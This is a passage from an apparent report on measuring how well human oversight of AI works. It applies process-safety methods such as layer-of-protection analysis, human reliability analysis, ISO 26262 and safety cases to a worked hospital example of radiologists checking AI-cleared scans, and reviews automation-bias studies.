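Nothing happens without the clerk's approval, but Baum and Laux would not call someone who approves by routine an overseer. The formal type can also change with the clerk's behaviour. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a lender that considered only a credit agency's score. This looked like an endpoint action, but they class it as trivial monitoring because a machine could easily have done the same.

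A growing number of people have to approve what an AI does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, ask their users to approve actions along the way. Users therefore have to oversee their own tools, and after enough prompts some stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call "approval fatigue".

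A high approval rate does not prove that a radiologist examined the scans. Of the 8,600 scans that the hospital's AI clears, 8,550 really are clear, so a perfect radiologist would agree with the AI on 99.4% of them, while one who approved every result without looking would agree on 100%. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to check how they judge the scans that the AI got wrong.

**The remote supervisor.** According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), the car industry divides remote operation into driving, assistance and monitoring. A person supervising twenty vehicles can hardly drive them all, so they mostly assist. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a standard definition of remote assistance, in which a human gives information or advice when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage.

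Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered a supervisor of a fleet of automated vehicles. The supervisor does not watch the fleet continuously. The vehicles refer critical situations to the supervisor but make urgent decisions themselves. The supervisor can change a route, call in help or put a vehicle into a safe state. The supervisor is a gate when a vehicle waits at an obstruction for advice, but is at most a switch for the other vehicles.

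This arrangement can provide handover but is poorly suited to error detection. A vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow will not send a request for help, because it has not detected a problem. Workload is also a limit. If each vehicle needed three minutes of attention once an hour, twenty would fill the whole hour, and some requests would arrive at the same time. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person could supervise 100 robots, though the measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. Those robots were not vehicles carrying passengers in traffic, so the studies do not settle whether twenty vehicles are too many.

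A monthly auditor reviews last month's decisions and can change only future ones, so the role is asynchronous and systemic. If the organisation held the decisions back until the review, Baum and Laux would count the role as synchronous, however long the delay, because the auditor could still stop an output before it took effect.

A small audit may find few of the AI's misses. The hospital's AI clears about 717 scans a month, including one or two with bleeds that the radiologists also missed. An auditor who rereads 100 of these scans at random each month would find such a bleed about once every four months, even if she never overlooked one. She would find more by rereading more scans or by choosing those where a miss is most likely.

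Oversight can also be discouraging work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, each checking at least five a week. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their feedback made any difference. The organisers used it to update the assistant only once. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Eight people on one course are a small sample, but a hospital auditor could be in the same position if nobody tells her what became of her reports.

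If an engineer can only switch a system off, Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring. Baum and Laux would accept her as an overseer if the organisation had prepared her properly and her intervention could substantially reduce the risk. Whether it could depends on what happens after the system stops. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with automated vehicles and notes that many seemed to require first responders, who had to get remote assistance or disable the self-driving functions by hand. An engineer who can only stop such a car may leave it blocking an ambulance.

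In the hospital, switching off the AI is safe as long as enough radiologists are available to read the scans without it. But the engineer cannot use the switch to correct an individual missed bleed. Switching the system off to avoid the 50 misses would also lose the 950 correct flags, so she will sensibly leave it on unless it fails badly.

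## How safety engineers measure the risk that oversight removes

The protection patients get from an off switch, a monthly audit or a radiologist's second look depends on how often each one fails. Safety engineers try to measure these failure rates, and they count a person as a safeguard only if someone can show how often that person succeeds. Their methods come mostly from chemical plants, nuclear power stations and cars.

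### Layers of protection

The most direct of these methods is *layer of protection analysis*, or LOPA, which engineers use at plants where a single accident could kill many people. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes it as a way to assess the balance between the risk of a process and the measures that reduce it. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety.) The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and works through four steps:

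1. Identify the *initiating event* that starts the scenario, and estimate how many times a year it happens.
2. List the *protection layers*, the safeguards that could each stop the scenario without help from the others.
3. Estimate each layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed.
4. Multiply the yearly frequency by these probabilities, and compare the result with a target.

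Suppose the level gauge on a petrol tank sticks once in ten years while the tank is filling. An operator who hears a separate high-level alarm can stop the pump, but fails to do so one time in ten. If the level keeps rising, an automatic valve should close, but it fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The risk reduction factor of each layer is one divided by its probability of failure, so the operator's is 10 and the valve's is 100. If the company's target is one overflow in 100,000 years, it has to reduce the risk by another factor of 10.

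Analysts sometimes also multiply by the chance that the spilt petrol ignites or that somebody is nearby. These chances, called conditional modifiers, must be independent of everything else in the calculation, just as the layers must. If one power cut can disable both the alarm and the valve, multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 makes the tank look much safer than it is.

An engineer can calculate the valve's probability of failure from two known quantities. If it develops a hidden fault λ times a year and the company tests it every T years, its average probability of failure is about λT/2, because a fault arises on average halfway between two tests. With one hidden fault in 50 years and a yearly test, the result is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Engineers have no equally simple formula for the operator. They put an estimated human error probability in the same place in the calculation, and Chambers notes that it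 is difficult to establish whether operators remain as reliable as they were at first.

### The usual credit for an operator

According to HSE, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. One failure in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular review of all three.

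The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, limits the risk reduction a company can claim without special measures. Chambers reports that a company can claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for the ordinary control system, including the operators' actions, as a protection layer. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm with a human response as a low-integrity function if the company claims a factor of up to 10. If the company claims more, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together become a safety instrumented system, which has to meet the full standard. *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component* (Derbyshire, 2023) reviews a tool for justifying such a claim at safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers factors between 10 and 100.

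Specialists disagree about whether people can reduce risk by more than a factor of 10. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, put the practical limit for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at one failure in ten "or a little better", even when a company controls every human factor very well. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, present a method from Dow Chemical that can show whether a factor of 10 is justified, but it does not cover a factor of 100. So a company may in principle claim one failure in a hundred, but it will have to do most of the work of proving it.

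Even the factor of 10 comes with conditions. Bridges and colleagues set out several, drawing on the chemical industry's guidelines:

- No single failure may disable both the operator and another layer. If an operator's own mistake started the scenario, the same operator earns no credit for correcting it, because the tiredness or bad instruction behind the mistake may still be there.
- The operator must have time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. The time allowed should normally be no more than half of what the process takes to become dangerous, and should exceed five minutes for work in the control room and ten for work out in the plant.
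- Everyone who might be on shift, including holiday cover, must have training in that particular response.
- The site must keep evidence, preferably from drills, that people succeed often enough, and somebody must audit it, typically after a year and then every five years.

Bridges and colleagues reject the belief, held by some organisations, that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim the factor of 10. Their objection applies equally to the yes-or-no answers on the European checklist.

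They also give an example of such evidence from 98 drills, covering twelve alarm responses, at three companies' plants in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator responded correctly within the time limit. Average response times ranged from 2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

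These drills are better evidence than most companies have, but the card told the operator about the alarm, so they could not show how often people fail to notice one, as Bridges and colleagues acknowledge. Each response was also drilled only a few times. An operator who failed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing five drills in a row, and it takes 29 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Together, the 98 successes suggest a rate below about 3%, provided that the operators and alarms are similar enough to combine.

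### The radiologist as a layer

In the hospital's scenario, the initiating event is a bleed that the AI misses, and the radiologist is the layer that may stop it from harming the patient.

| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the AI misses per year | 50 | 50 |
| Radiologists' catch rate | 90% | 60% |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Risk reduction factor | 10 | 2.5 |
| Bleeds still undetected per year | 5 | 20 |

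The hospital's assumption of 90% is the same as the usual credit for an operator who answers an alarm. But no alarm sounds when the AI misses a bleed, so the radiologist has to discover the failure herself, despite a negative result from the software.

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. A group of regulators and companies, the Process Safety Leadership Group, later produced *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which distinguishes operators who respond to an overflow from operators who must detect it. Analysts should not count occasional, ad hoc checks as reducing the risk. Operators are more likely to detect an overflow if they have time formally set aside for checks at fixed intervals. By the same reasoning, a hospital should not count on radiologists to catch the AI's misses if it expects them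 to check only when the list of waiting scans is short.

It is less clear how much credit a measured factor of 2.5 deserves. HSE's low-integrity class allows any factor up to 10. Under the calculation method of Bridges and colleagues, a safeguard that fails more than one time in ten gets no credit, so a strict analyst would plan for 50 undetected bleeds a year even though the hospital's own test suggests 20. The strict rule is sensible for a plant whose figures are guesses, but a hospital with a good test of its own has less reason to ignore the result. It should still allow for the possibility that its radiologists did better under test than they do on an ordinary night.

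Suppose the hospital decides it can tolerate no more than 5 undetected bleeds a year. It must then reduce the remaining 20 by a further factor of 4. A second radiologist who independently caught three quarters of them would achieve this, but would have to do almost 8,600 extra readings a year to find 15 bleeds. Better software might be cheaper. If the AI missed only 25 bleeds and the radiologists still caught 60% of them, 10 would go undetected. But an improved AI would probably pick up the easier bleeds first, and the radiologists might then catch a smaller share of the rest.

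The calculation so far covers only the AI's misses. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a correct flag, her error is the initiating event, so the hospital cannot count her as the safeguard against it. The hospital has to analyse that scenario separately and find a different safeguard.

### Why the second look is not independent

The AI misses 5% of bleeds. If radiologists missed 10% of bleeds, independently of the AI, both would miss the same 0.5%, or 5 of the hospital's 1,000 bleeds. The test implies that both miss the same 20.

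One reason could be that the same scans are hard for both the AI and the radiologist. Both can miss a bleed that is very faint or hidden by the patient's movement in the scanner. Radiologists may well find 90% of all bleeds but only 60% of the ones the AI has missed.

The other reason is that the radiologist sees the AI's answer first. Chambers lists three situations in which HSE would refuse credit for an operator: the operator relies on the sensor and display of the ordinary control system, acts through equipment belonging to another layer, or has other demands on their time. A radiologist who begins with the AI's all-clear is in the first situation, because part of her information comes from the system that has just failed. On a busy shift she is also in the third. Experiments have measured how far people follow a wrong answer once they have seen it, but an engineer doesn't need those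 results to refuse to treat the two readings as independent.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, suggests using AI as an independent check on an operator, with an alert when the two disagree. The hospital could do this by having the radiologist record her own reading before seeing the software's result. The AI then couldn't influence her first judgement. Both could still miss the same faint bleeds, so the hospital would still have to measure the catch rate instead of multiplying 5% by 10%.

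Some other remedies add less protection than they seem to. Adelard warns that identical AI systems can all fail from the same fault, so running the same software twice would not give the hospital another layer of protection. The hospital might also send scans to a second reader whenever the AI reports low confidence, but this would leave out the misses about which the AI is confident, and those may matter most here. Adelard also says that confidence values are at best approximations, which should not be used as probabilities in a reliability calculation, and that a monitor that depends on the AI's own output has many of the same weaknesses as the AI.

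### Predicting human error

The hospital could measure its catch rate because the AI was already in use. An engineer judging a design that nobody has used yet has to predict the rate, using techniques known as *human reliability analysis*. The analyst starts with a typical error probability for the kind of task and adjusts it for the conditions in which people will work.

The best-known technique, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), grew out of work on American nuclear power stations. The analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for factors such as stress, and combines the steps in a tree of possible outcomes. THERP also accounts for dependence between steps. If the previous step has failed, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and raises the error probability for the next step accordingly.

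| Dependence on the earlier failure | Probability of failing too | If *N* = 0.1 | Undetected bleeds out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.10 | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 11 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 28 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 50 |

The hospital's measured failure rate of 0.4 lies between moderate and high dependence. THERP's formulas describe successive human actions, so applying them to an AI and a radiologist is only an analogy. But they show how much a factor of 10 shrinks when the second check depends on the first. If the hospital had done this calculation before buying the software, it would have had reason to doubt the 90% figure.

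HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) is quicker. It has a short list of general task types and a longer list of *error-producing conditions*, such as unfamiliarity, lack of time or inexperience, each with a maximum multiplier. A complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill starts at 0.16. A signal that is hard to pick out from its background can multiply this by up to 10, and the analyst judges what proportion *p* of the full effect applies:

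error probability = 0.16 × [(10 − 1) × *p* + 1]

An analyst who thinks that faint bleeds justify a tenth of the effect gets 0.30, while a colleague who thinks they justify three tenths gets 0.59. The hospital's figure of 0.4 lies between the two, but neither analyst could have known that. The hospital would expect 15 undetected bleeds a year based on the first estimate and 30 based on the second. HSE warns that such techniques need to be applied by experts and are open to user error.

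Bridges and colleagues adapt a third technique, SPAR-H, for operators who answer alarms. Their multipliers give some idea of what matters most:

- Too little time makes failure certain, and barely adequate time multiplies errors by 10.
- Poor or absent training multiplies them by 10.
- A missing or misleading display multiplies them by 20, as does extreme fatigue.
- A boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies them by 5.

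The last of these sounds much like reading cleared scans. The method also accounts for practice, multiplying a starting error rate of 0.0008 by a factor that depends on how often each operator performs or rehearses the response. For a response practised once a year, this factor is about 27, which gives 0.022. Bridges and colleagues consider slight fatigue normal in the process industry, and it doubles the figure. They also consider it normal for a site to have no rules for spoken communication, which triples the figure if the response needs coordination. With both, the error rate is 0.13, so operators working in these ordinary conditions would earn no credit.

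Bridges and colleagues never allow credit in LOPA when nobody has seen the fault before. An overseer of AI may face many such faults, since it is hard to list in advance all the ways a trained model can go wrong.

Companies do not always use these techniques well. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined in detail seven of the analyses that fuel companies sent HSE after Buncefield. Human factors seemed to dominate several probabilities in every one. Most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain, and only one included a test of how far its result depended on an assumption. Some analysts had divided a human task into several parts and multiplied the error probabilities as if the parts were independent. If five checks each fail one time in ten, this method gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five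 will fail, even if the same exhausted person carries them all out.

Chambers adds that focusing on the number can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the errors. His account of what changed after Buncefield supports this. Before the explosion, companies relied on operators both to fill the tanks and to prevent overfilling. Afterwards, they kept the operators and added an electromechanical final layer of protection.

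### Controllability in cars

Car engineers use a coarser scale from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They imagine that a function fails in traffic and estimate how many drivers, or other people involved, could still avoid harm.

| Class | Name | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
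| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine the class with how severe the injuries could be and how often the driving situation arises. The result determines how rigorously they must develop the part, on a scale from A to D, the strictest. For a failure that could kill in a very common situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. The required level falls when engineers judge that drivers can handle a failure more easily, so a manufacturer that overrates its drivers will build a less reliable car.

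The thresholds roughly match those for plant operators, with credit starting at 90%. A driver population that avoided harm 60% of the time would be in the same class as one that never did. However, controllability measures the share of people who can cope with a failure, while a catch rate measures the share of errors that people catch. A 60% catch rate at a hospital could mean that every radiologist catches six misses in ten, or that some catch nearly all of them and others hardly any. The hospital would need a different remedy in each case.

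Testing has the same sample-size problem as the alarm drills. According to the standard's guidance, a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed shows only that controllability is at least 85%, with 95% confidence.

Controllability is also an awkward measure for AI. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a brake controller that sends the wrong signal. An AI that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may be working as designed, and a companion standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* covers such cases. If a car has no driver, the only people left to avoid the harm are others on the road.

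### Stating the claim in a safety case

Engineers need to explain where a risk reduction factor came from and when it applies. They do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and that other industries followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets the goals, and the company has to argue that it meets them.

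Habli and colleagues propose a BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) safety case for AI, made up of connected arguments at several levels. The top level is an ethical argument about how to balance safety against other values, and about who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. The next level covers each complete system in its setting, and the level below that covers the AI models, whether built for one purpose or for general use.

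Oversight appears in two of these parts. In the system argument, it is one way to control risk, alongside redundancy and automatic monitoring. In the ethical argument, it depends on respect for human autonomy, because people who cannot exercise their own judgement are a weak control. Habli and colleagues mention organisations in which staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. A radiologist who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary override may keep quiet about a doubtful scan, and the hospital's probability of failure then depends partly on how its managers respond to overrides.

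The hospital might set out its claim like this:

- **Claim:** when the AI clears a scan that shows a bleed, the radiologist detects the bleed at least 90% of the time.
- **Context:** adult head scans at this hospital, with the current version of the software and no more than a stated number of scans per shift.
- **Supporting claims:** the bleeds are visible to a trained reader, the radiologist has time to look for them, and she can change the result before anyone acts on it.
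- **Evidence:** a test with known AI errors hidden among ordinary scans, together with staffing records and software logs.
- **Grounds for confidence:** the errors in the test resemble those the AI makes in practice, and the radiologists did not know which scans were part of it.

Habli and colleagues use this last kind of argument to justify confidence in individual points in a case. In their example of a precise requirement, a satellite service that looks for wildfires must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire's start. "A trained radiologist reviews every result" is much vaguer, and would be true whatever share of errors the radiologist caught.

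The hospital's test shows that its claim of 90% is false. The hospital could claim 60% and add another safeguard, or change the way radiologists work and test them again. It cannot keep the old figure, since a safety case is supposed to change as evidence comes in. Engineers can also model who is responsible for each task as part of the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue more generally that if engineers can give only weak assurance about one component, the design should normally include another that compensates for it, such as a *guard*, a relatively simple check whose reliability they can establish much more firmly. Many organisations that use AI in effect use a human as the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning implies that these organisations need stronger evidence about the human than about the AI, but they usually have weaker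 evidence. The hospital, for example, knew that its software found 95% of bleeds long before it knew what its radiologists did with the bleeds the software missed.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, a danger that a review highlighted after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. They also report that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Companies adopt them largely because the approach seems reasonable. The format does at least require the hospital to present its 90% figure alongside any supporting evidence, so a sceptical reader can see that there is none.

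### The human as the last barrier

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that proposed methods for assessing AI risk rely too heavily on humans as the ultimate barrier and assume that effective oversight is possible. They want companies to treat an operator's safety-critical task as one part of a barrier, specific to the site and dependent on training, staffing and the design of the work. They support their criticism with a couple of examples rather than a systematic count, and they concede that their own approach still lacks practical tools.

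Other work gives the criticism some support. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a University of York programme on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. Only one, on AI in ambulance response, had used a method for understanding the system of people, tasks and organisation in which the technology would operate. These were research projects with different aims, so the count is weak evidence of what hospitals or shipping companies do. But if specialists in assurance rarely study the overseer's working conditions, a hospital buying software probably won't either.

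Adelard's report, too, relies on human supervision as a safeguard while acknowledging how little anyone knows about it. It divides the handling of an AI error into stages, from a vague sense that something may be wrong to a correction that prevents a recurrence. It notes that a wrong but highly plausible output may give the operator no sign of trouble, in which case the later stages never begin. The report lists how to help operators detect AI errors as a subject for further research.

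Defenders of human oversight can reply that these methods count people's failures more readily than their rescues. LOPA starts from scenarios that an analyst has thought of, so it has no row for a person who prevents an accident nobody foresaw, and such rescues can never be counted under the rule that denies credit for novel faults. People can also prevent harm that a machine would cause by being too cautious. Bridges and colleagues value operators partly because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down a plant unnecessarily. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety engineers to consider recovery as well as loss, both before and after a situation gets worse.

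Habli and colleagues give an example of this from intensive care. Under the standard procedure, nurses need a written prescription before they give a drug by infusion. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, a nurse may start the infusion on the doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription would prevent this adjustment and could delay urgent treatment. The example concerns people adapting to familiar pressures, so it is only indirect evidence that they would notice a new kind of AI error.

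The reply is a good reason to keep people involved, but it can't justify a number. An engineer who wrote down a factor of 10 for unforeseen rescues would be guessing, and the hospital's 20 undetected bleeds are a foreseen problem that its radiologists have already failed to solve. The reply is strongest as an argument about how to design the work. The hospital's AI looks only for bleeds, while a radiologist who reads the whole scan may also notice a fracture or a tumour. The calculation that starts with 50 missed bleeds leaves out these other findings, and the hospital would lose many of them if it had radiologists look only at the areas the AI had marked to save time.

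## Whether overseers notice when the AI is wrong

An engineer can put a catch rate of 60% into a risk calculation without knowing why radiologists miss the other 40% of the AI's errors. Human-factors specialists want to know why, and they can draw on plenty of experiments, many of them with doctors. However, the AI in these experiments usually errs far more often than the hospital's AI does.

### Sensitivity and response bias

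Psychologists treat the radiologist's task as one of signal detection. Each cleared scan gives her an impression, weak or strong, that something is there. Scans with a bleed tend to give a stronger impression than scans without one, but not always, so she has to set a threshold above which she will report a bleed. *Signal detection theory* provides one measure of how well she can tell the two kinds of scan apart and a separate measure of where she sets that threshold.

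The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of hidden bleeds that she reports, which is the catch rate under another name. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of clear scans on which she reports a bleed that isn't there. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check an AI's work:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
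- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* turns a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. A *d′* of zero means that she is guessing. The criterion expresses her *response bias*: a positive *c* means that she is reluctant to report a bleed, and a negative *c* that she is quick to. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone.)

The hospital measured only the hit rate. Suppose its radiologists also raise a false alarm on 1% of the clear scans. We can compare them with hypothetical radiologists who are equally good at telling abnormal scans from clear ones but need less evidence to flag a scan.

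| | The hospital's radiologists | Colleagues with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds caught, out of 50 | 30 (60%) | 45 (90%) |
| False alarms, out of 8,550 | 86 (1%) | 830 (9.7%) |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Criterion *c* | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The colleagues reach the 90% catch rate that the hospital had assumed, but they raise about 50 extra false alarms for each extra bleed they catch. A manager who saw only the catch rates would conclude that they were better at reading scans. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that people can score better on a test that counts only hits by being more suspicious, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The hospital could do this by including scans that show no bleed but have harmless oddities that look a little like one.

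Small tests can also produce a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the total, so a radiologist who catches all five planted bleeds gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

An AI's recommendation can change how much evidence people require for a decision without changing their overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that people who see a recommendation first confuse whether the AI is right with whether the evidence is sufficient, and that this changes which errors they make. Two hospital departments with the same accuracy could therefore miss very different numbers of bleeds.

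### One bleed in 172 cleared scans

A radiologist who reads 30 cleared scans a shift will be given one with a hidden bleed about once every six shifts. If she misses it, she won't be told that day and may never be.

She also has a perfectly good reason to expect nothing. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to report a bleed when the evidence is more likely under "bleed" than under "no bleed" by at least this factor:

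(clear scans ÷ scans with a bleed) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The first ratio is 9 to 1 among all the hospital's scans, 171 to 1 among those the AI has cleared, and about 1 to 2 among those it has flagged. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that a person working with an alerting system should use a low threshold after an alert and a high one when there is none. So a radiologist who demands more evidence after the AI clears a scan is following the theory, and as a result she will fail to catch some of the AI's misses.

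How much more evidence she should demand depends on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to raise a false alarm. With the assumed 1% of false alarms, the hospital's radiologists behave as if a miss were about 12 times as bad, and the colleagues with the lower threshold as if it were roughly 170 times as bad. A missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm may take a second reader ten minutes, so the hospital may prefer the colleagues' policy. But it has probably never chosen between the two policies, and its radiologists have set their threshold by habit.

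Experiments confirm that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* likewise reports that clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers at 1% prevalence that clinicians found when half the cases had cancer. False alarms fell slightly at the low prevalence, though not significantly, roughly as one would expect from a higher threshold for reporting cancer.

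Missed bleeds are rarer still at the hospital, appearing in 0.6% of the scans the AI clears. One scan in ten shows a bleed, which may keep the radiologists in practice. But the AI flags 95% of these bleeds, so seeing them may do little to make a radiologist suspicious of an unflagged scan.

### Following a wrong answer and missing what the AI left out

*Automation bias* leads to two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission when they follow a wrong output without checking it enough, as when a radiologist accepts one of the AI's 450 false flags. They make an error of omission when they overlook something the system did not report, such as one of the 50 bleeds the AI missed.

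Testing how radiologists handle false flags may reveal little about how they handle missed bleeds, because the software gives them no spot to examine when it misses one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read twenty examinations with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The software produced at least one false finding in half of the examinations. The study did not test what happens when the software leaves an aneurysm unmarked, so it cannot help explain the hospital's 20 undetected bleeds.

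*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on radiologists, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
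|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. The readers believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the study didn't use one, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine.

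Not every miss after an all-clear is caused by automation bias, either. To find out how many of the 20 misses are, the hospital would have to learn how many of the same 50 bleeds its radiologists find without the software. If they would find 31 instead of 30, the all-clear causes almost none of the misses, and the radiologists miss the bleeds because they are faint. If they would find 40, seeing the all-clear accounts for half of the misses.

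### Appropriate reliance

A radiologist could avoid automation bias by ignoring the AI, but she would lose its help. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by recording people's own answers before showing them the AI's, then looking only at cases where the two differ and one is correct.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, saw a language model's answers with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

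In 171 cases, the model was right and the physician was initially wrong, and physicians switched to the model's answer in 64% of them. In another 48, the model was wrong and the physician was initially right, and physicians kept their own answer in 65%. The two rates are similar overall, but not when the cases are separated by whether the sources seemed to support the model.

| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
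|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians seem to treat citations as a sign of quality, and they are misled when a wrong answer carries a convincing one. The groups are small, though, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already found the model persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably as a result.

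### Doctors who received wrong advice at random

Randomised trials avoid that difficulty. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

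Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the gap came entirely from the three cases with errors, physicians given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases, on average.

The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but automation bias is only one possible reason. Physicians with good advice got help on three cases where the others did not, so there would be some gap even if everyone spotted and ignored every error. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show how far the flawed advice reduced physicians' accuracy below their unaided level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice did reduce accuracy significantly below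 the unaided level in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

Wrong advice is harder to define when the harm is discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a Joint Research Centre experiment on this that is much larger than the medical trials. The researchers created a small labour and credit market, first recruiting 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, as a stand-in for creditworthiness.

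The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results from an applicant's profile. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models did not. The generic models came to favour men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. 460 decided alone, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. Both AIs graded each applicant and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

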